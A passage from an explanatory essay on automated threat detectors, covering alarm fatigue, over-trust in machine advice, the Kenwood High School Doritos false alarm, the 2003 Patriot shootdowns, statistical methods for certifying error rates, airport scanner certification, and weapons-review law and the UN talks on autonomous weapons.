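A reviewer who sees hundreds of false alarms for each real one may answer late, check carelessly, or stop answering. If the reviewer of the d′ = 3 detector spends 15 seconds on each alarm, finding one gun would take about three hours of looking at false alarms. In a 1995 experiment, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton found that the share of alarms most people responded to roughly matched the share that were true. If reviewers did that here, they would check one alarm in 717 and almost certainly miss the real one.

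This is partly sensible, since an alarm that is rarely correct deserves less weight. It does harm when the person also looks less carefully, because that lowers their sensitivity. If a tired reviewer's d′ drops from 3 to 2, they can confirm at best 22% of real threats under the district's cost ratio, instead of 62%. Telling reviewers to be more vigilant won't restore their sensitivity for long if the alarms stay as they are.

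Adding a layer of review is one remedy. According to the inspector general's figures for Baltimore County, Omnilert's own monitoring staff dismissed 96% of the objects that the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded needed police. Of every 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four needed police. Matthews points out that the rest weren't all mistakes, since some were replica weapons or things worth a closer look. The district's staff had an easier job than the company's, but nearly all the alerts they saw still didn't need police.

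### Over-trust

Reviewers can also defer to a machine that is completely unreliable. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people took part in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight grey pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. The participant judged whether it had shown enemies or civilians, heard a humanoid robot's opinion, judged again, and decided whether to fire a missile. Participants didn't know that the robot's opinion was random.

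When the robot disagreed, people reversed their judgement 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. They also reversed the decision to fire or hold fire in 62% of those cases. When it agreed, they kept their first answer 99% of the time. A physically present robot had no more influence than one on a screen. In a second experiment, the most humanlike robot was modestly more persuasive than the least humanlike one.

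The experiment is weaker evidence of gullibility than it appears. Participants got no feedback, so they could not learn that the robot was useless, and a person who is right 72% of the time should switch if they believe an independent adviser is right more often. Those who switched had been only 49% confident in their first answer, against 66% for those who kept theirs. Switching at random would have cut accuracy to about 46%, so participants still used some of what they had seen. They were also less willing to reverse a judgement of "civilian" than one of "enemy". The robot had told them it was programmed to process imagery but could be wrong, and that was enough for most of them to give its advice weight. Reviewers of real alarms often do not learn how their past confirmations turned out either.

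*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and then answered again. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short training course could therefore do harm if it only moves operators from the first group to the second.

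Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 West Point cadets and compared the cadets with 702 similar people from the earlier sample. The cadets were less prone to over-reliance, and their trust was better calibrated. West Point teaches its students about AI and military decisions, which may explain the result, but Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove it. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and none answered it in combat.

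Other recent evidence points the same way but is inconclusive. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), wrong suggestions misled people with prior AI experience in 32% of cases and people without it in 40%. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, nobody who had a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and several doubted that a computer understood morality. Holbrook's participants might have given similar accounts, so people's written reasons are weak evidence of what influenced their decisions.

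A reviewer's experience with the detector can produce either over-trust or fatigue. Reviewers learn to accept alarms without checking them when nearly all are real, and to ignore them when nearly all are false. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more errors of over-reliance when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

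### How much of the decision is the reviewer's

Governments often answer worries about autonomous weapons by promising that a person will stay involved. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how much that person contributes. Their example is a weapon that classifies each object it detects as a target or not, and an operator who sees the classification, has some information of their own, and makes the final choice. The person's share of causal responsibility is

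share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is whether the weapon engages the object, and Y is the machine's classification. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when an outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. The top line is how uncertain the outcome still is to someone who knows the machine's classification. The share is zero for an operator who always follows the machine and 100% for one whose choices have no connection with its classifications.

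Douer and Meyer then assume that one object in five is a target, that a false alarm is two thirds as bad as a miss, and that the operator is perfectly rational, knows how good the machine is and has independent information. Their main results are:

- If the machine's d′ is more than twice the person's, the person's share is below 20%, and beyond three times it is close to zero.
- If the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40–60% when both are good and 60–80% when both are poor.
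- If the person is more than three times as sensitive, the share is close to 100%.

They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be futile, and that it may expose operators to blame for outcomes they hardly influenced. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator but their β values differ more than tenfold, the operator's share rises from under 10% to 40–50%. An operator who thinks the designers set the wrong cost ratio has good reason to overrule a more sensitive detector.

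The formula measures a person's influence on the decision, which isn't always useful. An operator who flipped a coin would score 100%. In Holbrook's first experiment, participants' final judgements matched the robot's random advice about 79% of the time, which gives them a share of roughly 75% if they chose "enemy" and "civilian" equally often. Their share should have been 100%, because a rational person would ignore random advice.

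The measure also undervalues a rare veto. Suppose a machine classifies 20 of 100 objects as targets, and the operator stops one of those 20 strikes and changes nothing else. The operator's share is 8%. If that strike would have killed a family, preventing it is most of the reason for having an operator. Douer and Meyer expect future weapons to be better than people at telling combatants from non-combatants. They may be right about recognition, but a low share would then show only that the operator seldom disagrees with the machine.

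### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

The false alarm over a bag of chips in Baltimore County went through several human checks. Taki Allen, who was 16, was eating Doritos with three friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. Omnilert's software flagged his hand, with a 90% probability of a gun according to the students' lawsuit. The company's monitoring staff looked at the image and forwarded it within seconds, an Omnilert spokesman told The Banner. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times that follow:

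- 7:04 p.m.: The alert goes out for review.
- 7:05–7:06: The district's director of school safety, a safety manager and a police representative look at it and cancel it.
- 7:17: The school's principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours.
- 7:23: The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

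Simpson (2026) reported in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* that the lawsuit describes at least six police cars and eight officers, several with guns drawn. The officers made all four boys kneel, handcuffed them and searched them. One officer said, "It's the Omnilert", and another thanked the boys for not running away, which "would have been a real problem".

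The trained reviewers correctly cancelled the alert in two minutes, 17 minutes before police arrived. Their decision didn't stop the police response because the alert had also gone to 15 people outside the review, five from the school system and ten from the police. The district says it notified administrators for awareness only. The principal opened the alert from a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could hide the cancellation. The principal noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police who had already cleared the grounds.

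The district had designed a series of checks but built something closer to the reverse, in which one person's confirmation was enough. If each of 15 people could start a police response alone, and each independently confirmed 2% of false alarms, 26% of false alarms would bring police, compared with 2% for a single reviewer. Adding reviewers makes a system safer only if one reviewer's rejection binds the others.

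Each step also removed information. The software's score became an image, the image became a report of a person with a weapon, and the cancellation was lost. The dispatch experiment showed that a report like that can lead officers to shoot a man holding a phone.

The first check failed because the reviewers and the software used the same picture. Omnilert's spokesman said the bag looked like a gun to most people even when they knew it wasn't one. Police showed the image to Allen, who said it looked like a bag of chips. The district's team rejected the same image within two minutes, so it was possible to tell from the picture that the bag wasn't a gun.

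The inspector general found no bias in the software but recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, move staff from text messages to the company's app and hold training twice a year. Earlier training had supposedly taken place, but investigators found no attendance logs. Charles County, another Maryland district that uses Omnilert, sends alerts only to its security team. Its safety director says it has had no false positives, but he also describes contacting parents about toy weapons, so he is probably counting only alarms that reached the police.

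A few weeks after Kenwood, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County, where they moved students and found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. The four Kenwood students sued on 17 November 2026. They want a court to bar the system until the county has adequate ways to verify alerts and communicate cancellations, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them. The demand about cancellations matters more in the Kenwood case, because the county had verified that alert correctly.

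### One minute to check a missile

Douer and Meyer find that a weapon that waits for approval and one that fires unless someone objects can leave the operator the same share of responsibility, but only if time plays no part. Kenwood had time for a second opinion, but there was very little time in the two fatal Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait tracked a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq. The system classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like the battery's own, and the jet did not answer the electronic identification query. The crew fired, killing both airmen. A British military inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The battery lacked some of its communications equipment, so the crew couldn't see the wider airspace.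 The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

A person approved the shot, but almost all of that person's information came from the radar that had made the mistake. In Meyer and Kuchar's formula, the combined sensitivity equals the machine's when the reviewer's d′ is zero. The crew had also been trained to give the alarm more weight than it deserved. Coalition aircraft flew about 4,600 sorties for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. Even if the system were 1,000 times more likely to classify a missile as a "missile" than to classify an aircraft as one, and each sortie gave it one chance to err, a "missile" classification would be correct only about 18% of the time.

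The second shootdown came on 2 April, after commanders had tried to add more human control. According to Scharre's later book *Army of None*, batteries were keeping their launchers on standby so that no missile could launch unless someone acted. When a false ballistic missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready in case it was real, meaning only to prepare for a decision about whether to fire. One battery was still in automatic mode, so readying its launchers caused it to fire. The battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

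Trusting the machine less isn't a safe rule either. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. Data from the ship's Aegis combat system showed the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported it descending. Kahn and colleagues cite this as the opposite failure, in which a crew under extreme stress replaced the system's correct answer with its own wrong one.

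When there is only a minute to decide, a person can contribute more before the alarm than after it. Beforehand, they have hours to think and can use information from outside the battery to decide whether the automatic mode should be used when nearly everything in the sky is friendly, and how long the system must track an object before it may classify it as a missile.

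## How much testing it takes to certify an error rate

People deciding in advance whether a system may act automatically need to know how often it makes mistakes, and a certificate is one way to provide that information. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) defines certification as determining whether a system conforms to a set of criteria or standards. For a threat detector, the criteria would be a minimum hit rate and a maximum false-alarm rate. A certificate would also need to state a confidence level and the operating conditions tested (places, people, sensors and settings).

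A certificate for a school gun detector might state with 95% confidence that, in daylight and within 20 metres of the camera, the software at its present threshold detects at least 95% of handguns held in view and raises an alarm on fewer than one in 100,000 harmless people. The unit matters as much as the number, because a camera that records 30 frames a second takes about 2.6 million a day. A limit of one false alarm per 100,000 frames, instead of per 100,000 people, would allow each camera about 26 false alarms a day.

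The confidence level is a property of the test, not of the detector. At 95% confidence, a detector whose false-alarm rate is exactly at the limit would pass 5% of the time, and its certificate would look the same as that of a detector with a lower rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose a detector's true false-alarm rate is p, and testers show it n harmless cases that are independent of one another. The chance that it raises no false alarm at all is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, the testers need enough cases to make that chance at most 5%:

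(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, n has to be about 3/p. Conversely, if n independent trials produce no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The rule also applies to misses, where each trial is a real threat. If some errors occur, the testers need more cases to support the same claim.

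| Claim, with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no errors | With one error | With three errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate above 95% | 59 | 93 | 153 |
| False-alarm rate below 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 773 |
| False-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 | 775,000 |
| False-alarm rate below 4.7 in 100 million | 64 million | 101 million | 165 million |

The last row shows the rate, earlier rounded to 5 in 100 million, that the d′ = 3 detector reaches at its best threshold when one encounter in 10,000 involves a threat. A camera network that sees 10,000 harmless people a day would collect 300,000 encounters in a month but would need more than 17 years to collect 64 million.

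A detector's true error rate also has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate is half the limit, it passes the error-free test only 22% of the time, and if its rate is a tenth of the limit, it passes 74% of the time. A vendor that fails will adjust the software and try again. If ten versions whose true rates are all at the limit each take a fresh test, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes, so a certificate should mention the failed attempts.

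Commercial aviation has an even stricter standard. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a failure that could compromise safety must have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through testing would take about 3 billion flight hours without a failure. Aircraft engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of parts and the backups among them. They can't do this for a neural network, because it has no separate parts whose failure rates they could combine.

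Hobbs and colleagues recommend run time assurance as a way around this problem for some systems. A simple mechanism that engineers can verify sits between the complicated controller and the machine, and overrides unsafe commands. In May 2016, such a system pulled a US F-16 out of a dive after its student pilot had passed out. On an anti-drone turret, a stop that keeps the barrel from pointing at anyone on the ground would serve the same purpose, and engineers could verify it with a few tests, however badly the detector performed. This approach doesn't work for a gun detector, because no simple rule can distinguish a phone from a pistol.

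### Testing each group

A certificate also needs error rates for each group. Testers need about 530 harmless trials per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the earlier example's gap in false-alarm rates (10.8% against 16.7%) at the usual 5% significance level. They would need roughly 80 million per group at the strict threshold for one threat in 10,000 encounters, where the rates were about 5 and 20 per 100 million.

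An overall limit on false alarms gives small groups little protection. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which is about limits on the actions of AI agents, points out that the guarantee for a group loosens in proportion to how rare the group is. If a group makes up a tenth of the people a camera sees, a detector can meet an overall limit of 1% while raising false alarms on 10% of that group. A test that includes few people from a group also can't certify a low error rate for that group. Even if none of the 60 Black women in NPL's test of the UK police software had set off a false alarm, the test could only have shown that the true rate for Black women was below about 5%.

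### Why real trials count for less

The rule of three assumes that each trial is independent of the others, and successive video frames are not. If testers collect N frames in clips of m frames each, and results within a clip have a correlation of ρ, the frames carry about as much information as

N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 1,000 clips of 300 frames and a correlation of 0.5, the 300,000 frames are worth about 2,000. A test with no errors then puts the false-alarm rate below 0.15%, not below 0.001%. A month of footage from one school has a similar weakness, because the same pupils walk past every day with the same bags and phones.

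In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested software that finds cars in laser scans for automated vehicles, using two public datasets. To choose a threshold that keeps the share of wrong detections below 1%, they needed at least 299 independent cases, and 368 more to test it. The larger dataset has 6,019 frames, but they come from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. Patel and Jung ran 240 checks of whether a threshold chosen under one condition still met its limit under another. Of these, 168 gave a clear answer when each frame counted as a case, but only 5 did when each whole recording counted as one.

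Testers can find harmless people on any street, but they have to stage the threats. An actor in a test tends to hold the gun where the camera can see it, while an attacker may keep it in a bag until just before using it. If real attackers' scores are one standard deviation lower than the actors', a hit rate of 95% in the test becomes 74% in use. The 59 staged threats would therefore support the claimed hit rate only for staged threats.

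A computer can easily generate 64 million encounters, but simulation is much better at finding failures than at showing that they are rare. Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it. Suppose the simulator leaves out one kind of harmless object that always sets off the alarm and appears once in 100,000 encounters. The true false-alarm rate is then more than 200 times the limit in the last row of the table, and no number of simulated encounters would reveal it. To rule out such omissions, testers would need as many real encounters as they would to test the detector directly.

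### Choosing a threshold from the data

The discussion so far covers thresholds fixed before the test. Statisticians have also developed methods that use the test data to choose the threshold and still guarantee an error rate, without assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

One of them is conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024. For a limit of one false alarm per 1,000 harmless cases, it works like this:

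1. Collect harmless cases of the kind the system will meet, say 9,999 of them, and score each one.
2. Choose the lowest threshold at which (false alarms + 1) / (cases + 1) is no higher than the limit. Here that allows nine false alarms, so the threshold is the tenth-highest score.

This works because a new harmless case from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 10,000 places in the ranking, so the chance that it lands in the top ten and sets off an alarm is 10 in 10,000.

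That guarantee is an average over all the sets of cases the testers might have collected. By chance, about 46% of teams following these steps would end up with a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is above the limit, though usually not far above it. An average guarantee may be enough for a system that only sends an image to a reviewer, but a buyer of an armed system would want more assurance about the particular threshold it is getting.

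Learn then Test, the method that Patel and Jung use, gives that assurance:

1. Fix the limit, the acceptable chance of a wrong result (say 5%) and a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the data.
2. Start with the strictest candidate. Calculate how likely it would be to see so few false alarms if the true rate were at the limit.
3. If that probability is 5% or less, the candidate passes, and the next strictest one gets the same test.
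4. Stop at the first failure and use the last candidate that passed.

With 10,000 harmless cases and a limit of one false alarm in 1,000, a candidate threshold passes with four false alarms and fails with five. If its true rate were exactly at the limit, it would produce four or fewer 2.9% of the time and five or fewer 6.7% of the time, and the test allows at most 5%. Testers can try any number of candidates without raising the risk of error, provided they follow the list in order and stop at the first failure. They can end up with a threshold that is too lenient only by passing the first candidate whose true rate is above the limit, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

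The stronger guarantee raises the threshold from the tenth-highest score to about the fifth-highest. For a detector with d′ = 3, this lowers the hit rate from about 46% to 39%.

Both methods cap false alarms, so neither protects against misses unless the testers also set a limit on misses. When Patel and Jung's transferred thresholds still met the 1% limit, they kept at most 29% of the correct detections.

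The choice of error rate also matters because conformal risk control relies on the error never increasing as the threshold rises. The number of harmless people the system acts against meets this condition. The share of alarms that are false can rise, because a higher threshold can remove a real threat and leave a false alarm. For such measures, the original method can fail arbitrarily badly, according to Angelopoulos (2026) in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*. He proves a guarantee for a wider class of procedures, provided that their results stay stable, and applies it to predictions of reoffending across overlapping race and sex groups.

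### When the cases in use are different

All these guarantees assume that the cases in use come from the same source as the cases in the test. To see what happens when they don't, Patel and Jung chose a threshold in clear weather to keep wrong detections below 10% and then used it in rain. The share of wrong detections rose from 9% to 17%. The area under the ROC curve didn't fall (0.844 in clear weather, 0.856 in rain), so a vendor who reported only that figure would have seen no problem. The rain data came from 24 scenes, which also differed in location and traffic, so the size of the change is uncertain and rain may not be its only cause.

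A threshold that is safe for one detector may be unsafe for a better one. In one comparison, a threshold chosen for one detector was used with a second, separately trained detector on a different dataset. The second detector separated right from wrong detections much better, but its scores ran on a different scale, so the old threshold let through about 25% of the wrong detections instead of 8%.

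Several papers from 2026 try to determine how much of a guarantee remains after such a change. One approach adds a penalty for how different the new cases are. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* proves that the error rate can exceed the limit by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of test cases and cases in use, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one event. If 5% of test cases but 30% of cases in use occur at night, the distance is at least 0.25.

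The penalty is often too large for the result to be useful. *CRC-Screen* (2026), a method for spotting hazardous orders for synthetic DNA, held back one biological family at a time to simulate a new kind of threat, and measured distances of 0.19 to 0.44. A penalty of that size turns a 1% limit into a guarantee of 20% to 45%. A useful guarantee at a limit of one in 100,000 would need a penalty about that small, and measuring a distance that small would require a very large sample from the place of use.

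Another approach is to reweight the test cases. If rain makes up 5% of the test and 25% of the time in use, each rainy case counts five times and each dry one about 0.8 times. Weighting reduces the effective sample size, so 10,000 cases weighted this way carry about as much information as 5,400 unweighted ones. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) develops this approach and notes that large weights may require larger samples, while capping them generally biases the estimate. Its guarantee is also incomplete when testers have to estimate the weights, as they nearly always would. Reweighting cannot account for conditions that never appeared in the test.

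*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) addresses the temptation to keep checking the results and stop as soon as they are good. Its guarantee holds at every point during data collection, so testers may stop whenever they like. The guarantee extends to a setting that differs from the test, but only if testers know how much more or less likely each case is there.

Finally, operators can watch for changes in conditions and recalibrate. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) recommends this when conditions begin to shift, and cites a 2025 monitoring method by Prinster and colleagues. Monitors of this type keep a running measure of the evidence that conditions have changed, which is unlikely to grow large unless they have.

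Recalibration needs fresh cases with known answers, and for threat detectors almost all of these are harmless. A school collects thousands of harmless encounters a day and may never see an attack, so it could keep its false-alarm rate up to date, but its hit rate would still be based on the original tests with staged guns. These guarantees also don't cover an attacker who knows what was tested and does something else to defeat the threshold.

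### What airports already do

The closest working precedent for certifying a threat detector is the certification of machines that check airline baggage for explosives. Under a 1990 US law, the government must certify that such equipment works "under realistic air carrier operating conditions" before it can require airlines to use it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first machine in 1994. At its centre in Atlantic City, it tested a single unit of each model on a standard set of bags, some of which held real explosives, according to the National Research Council's *Configuration Management and Performance Verification of Explosives-Detection Systems* (1998).

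To pass, a baggage-screening machine had to reach a minimum detection rate, stay below a maximum false-alarm rate and process at least 450 bags an hour. Both rates are classified. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which took over after 2001, still sets them, along with the smallest amount of each explosive that a machine must find. *Aviation Security* (2019), by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes three stages of testing. A government laboratory checks the detection requirements, a second facility checks reliability and maintenance, and selected airports then try the machine in normal operation.

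A protocol written for the FAA and published by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory bodies, explains how to run such a test. The manufacturer sets the threshold beforehand and may not change it during the test. It must also provide the detection and false-alarm rates at other thresholds, which is in effect the ROC curve. Testers don't tell the manufacturer how often explosives will appear or where in the bags they will be.

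The protocol calculates the number of bags in two ways. Estimating a detection rate of about 90% to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 387 bags containing explosives. Distinguishing a machine that detects 90% from one that detects 85%, with a 5% risk of error either way, takes about 470. Both numbers are far larger than the 59 threats from the rule of three, partly because they allow for the misses that any real machine makes.

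Parts of the protocol weaken this evidence. It recommends running each bag through the machine at least six times with an explosive and six times without, to reduce the number of bags needed. In its model test, 120 bags produce 1,080 runs without explosives. No false alarms in 1,080 independent runs would put the rate below 0.3%, but if the result depends mostly on a bag's contents, the runs are closer to 120 independent trials, and the bound is closer to 2.5%. The manufacturer may also examine the standard bags, or a duplicate set, to choose its threshold. The threshold can then fit those particular bags, which is why Patel and Jung use separate data for choosing a threshold and testing it.

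The certified detection rate is an average across types of explosive, weighted by the FAA. If ten types counted equally, a machine could detect 90% overall and miss one type every time.

Where real explosives aren't allowed, testers use harmless imitations called simulants. Under the protocol, testers put the real explosive and the simulant in the same place in the same bag, take ten readings of each, and reject the simulant if the readings differ significantly. With only ten readings of each, a simulant whose average reading is off by one standard deviation would still pass about four times in ten. Testing gun detectors is simpler because a realistic replica is an excellent substitute for a pistol.

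The certified machines performed unevenly in airports. According to the National Academies' *Bulk Explosives Detection*, the first model detected explosives in San Francisco at 102% of the required minimum rate, close to the 106% it had achieved in the laboratory. The overall detection rate fell when operators resolved the alarms. The chapter's figures put false alarms between 50% and well over 100% above the certification limit. The chapter suggests this was partly because the test bags lacked many things that passengers pack, such as food and liquids. The test also counted any alarm on a bag with explosives as a detection, even if something else in the bag had triggered it. Under the same rule, a gun detector would be credited with a detection for flagging an armed attacker's phone.

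More than a decade later, a committee of the National Academies found that nobody was yet comprehensively collecting or analysing the false-alarm data that airports' machines recorded. Certification also reveals little about who gets stopped. In 2023 GAO noted that airport body scanners can refer some people, such as those wearing religious headwear, for extra screening more often than others. Machines can also fall below the standard after certification, and some units that the government removed from airports in 2015 and 2016 no longer met their requirements.

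### How far the airport model transfers

Airports can certify machines with a few hundred bags because a false alarm leads only to a closer look at a suitcase. TSA estimates that each percentage point of false alarms costs millions of dollars a year, which is tolerable. A school gun detector whose alarms go first to trained reviewers is similar, so a district could require a test of this size before buying one. For a turret that fires at people, a test of 387 harmless cases without a false alarm would be almost worthless, because it would show only that the false-alarm rate is below about 0.8%. A turret that sees 10,000 people a day could still shoot 77 of them.

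Explosives are also easier to define than threats. TSA can specify an explosive by its density and mass, and a laboratory can make a sample. It can obtain a pistol too, but it can't make a sample of dangerous intent, so a certificate could cover detecting guns but not detecting attackers. Bags also pass through the same tunnel under the same X-rays, while a street camera has to work in fog, crowds and darkness, each of which would need its own trials.

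Anti-drone turrets come closest to the airport case, because testers can fly real drones at them and mix in birds, balloons and light aircraft. But airport detection standards took two to seven years to go from approval to working machines, according to GAO, and a drone used in the war in Ukraine may be obsolete in much less time.

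## What reviews and audits check, and what they miss

No international rule sets a maximum false-alarm rate for autonomous weapons like the one the US government sets for baggage scanners. Before a weapon enters service, lawyers judge whether troops could use it lawfully and engineers judge whether it works. Both may look at error rates, but in most countries nobody has to approve a detection threshold.

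### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies to any state party that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Military lawyers usually do the work, and they ask much the same questions about a turret as about a rifle:

1. Does a treaty or customary rule ban this kind of weapon outright?
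2. Does it by its nature cause unnecessary suffering?
3. Can its users aim it at a specific military target and limit its effects?
4. Under what conditions would its use be lawful?

Error rates are relevant to the third question, and a reviewer can ask for test data. But the Protocol sets no error rate above which a weapon fails review, and a weapon passes if troops could use it lawfully somewhere. A turret that often mistakes fishing boats for attack craft could pass for use in waters that no fishing boat enters. Its safety then depends on the conditions attached to the approval, which outsiders seldom see because the Protocol doesn't require states to publish their reviews. Only a minority of its parties are known to have a standing review procedure. The United States reviews weapons under its own policy.

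An adjustable threshold makes legal review harder, because an operator can change the setting after lawyers approve the weapon. If the approved setting gives one false alarm per 100,000 harmless people, lowering the threshold by one standard deviation raises that to about 55, with no change to the gun or the code. Reviewers can guard against this by approving a range of settings along with the weapon.

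### The Pentagon's directive and its testers

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, including against adversaries who adapt, and designs that minimise the probability and consequences of failure. After a change to the software, testers must check that critical safety features still work. But the directive gives no maximum error rate and doesn't specify who sets a threshold.

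Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Weapons that need a person's approval to attack are exempt, and so are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as missiles. A supervised anti-drone turret guarding a base would need testing but not the senior review. It would lose the exemption if it began selecting people as targets by itself. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

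The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, reports to the defense secretary and Congress on whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. It publishes an annual report, but detailed hit rates are often classified. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people. The office concentrates on large programmes, so it may never review a cheap turret.

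### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of "high-risk" systems to test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Developers choose the thresholds themselves, so the Act does not ensure that they are strict. For most high-risk uses, developers also assess their own compliance, though regulators can demand the documents later.

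The EU AI Act lists software that dispatches police or ranks emergency calls as high-risk. A gun detector that only sends a picture to a school, whose staff then decide whether to call the police, may not be on that list. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it covers almost no weapons in this field. If a police force borrowed a military detector, the Act would apply to that use.

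The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as policing, and the Parliament and the member states backed a delay in spring 2026.

### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a provisional draft from the convention's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) dated December 2025, lists steps that states "should" take before deploying a lethal autonomous weapon. These include conducting legal reviews, testing the weapon, reducing bias in its data, and countering operators' tendency to over-trust it. States should also review later modifications that significantly affect how the weapon identifies,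 selects and engages targets. The draft sets no error rate and does not require anyone to record a threshold. Exchanging review practices is voluntary and subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty, asked for the word "significant" to be removed because it could excuse too many changes from review, and warned against relying on simulations as tests. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, some participants in the talks wanted earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability restored. Removing "significant" might mean that every software patch needs a legal review, but keeping it lets whoever makes a change call it minor. A numerical trigger would be better. A state could require a new review of any change, including a change of threshold, that raises a measured error rate by more than a fixed factor.

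The GGE's final report, adopted on 4 September 2026, describes lethal autonomous weapon systems as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this could bring sensors and analysis software under Article 36 if they are capable of feeding into an attack, though it's unclear whether states intended that. The wider reading would help with checking thresholds, because in a networked system the threshold may be in software far from the gun, and a review of the gun alone would miss it.

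Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report understated the progress of the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The CCW's 128 parties had to decide whether to negotiate one at a review conference in Geneva in November. They work by consensus, so any party can block a decision.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed on the last night of the talks. Løvold favours a treaty, but gives a specific account. Most states had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed.

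The experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the weapons. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The CCW is therefore unlikely to produce a binding rule on testing before 2029, and nothing in the talks so far suggests that such a rule would include a numerical requirement.

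### Chicago's gunshot alerts

A few American cities have examined the alarm records of gunshot detectors in use. These systems use microphones instead of cameras, but their alerts also send armed police who expect to find a gunman. In Chicago, when ShotSpotter's sensors flagged a noise, a company employee listened to the recording. Police analysts passed confirmed alerts to dispatchers, who gave them the same priority as a gun crime in progress.

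The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers 50,176 confirmed alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1% of all alerts and 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome. Officers documented stopping 1,740 people after 1,056 alerts, and recovered at least one gun in 152 of those cases.

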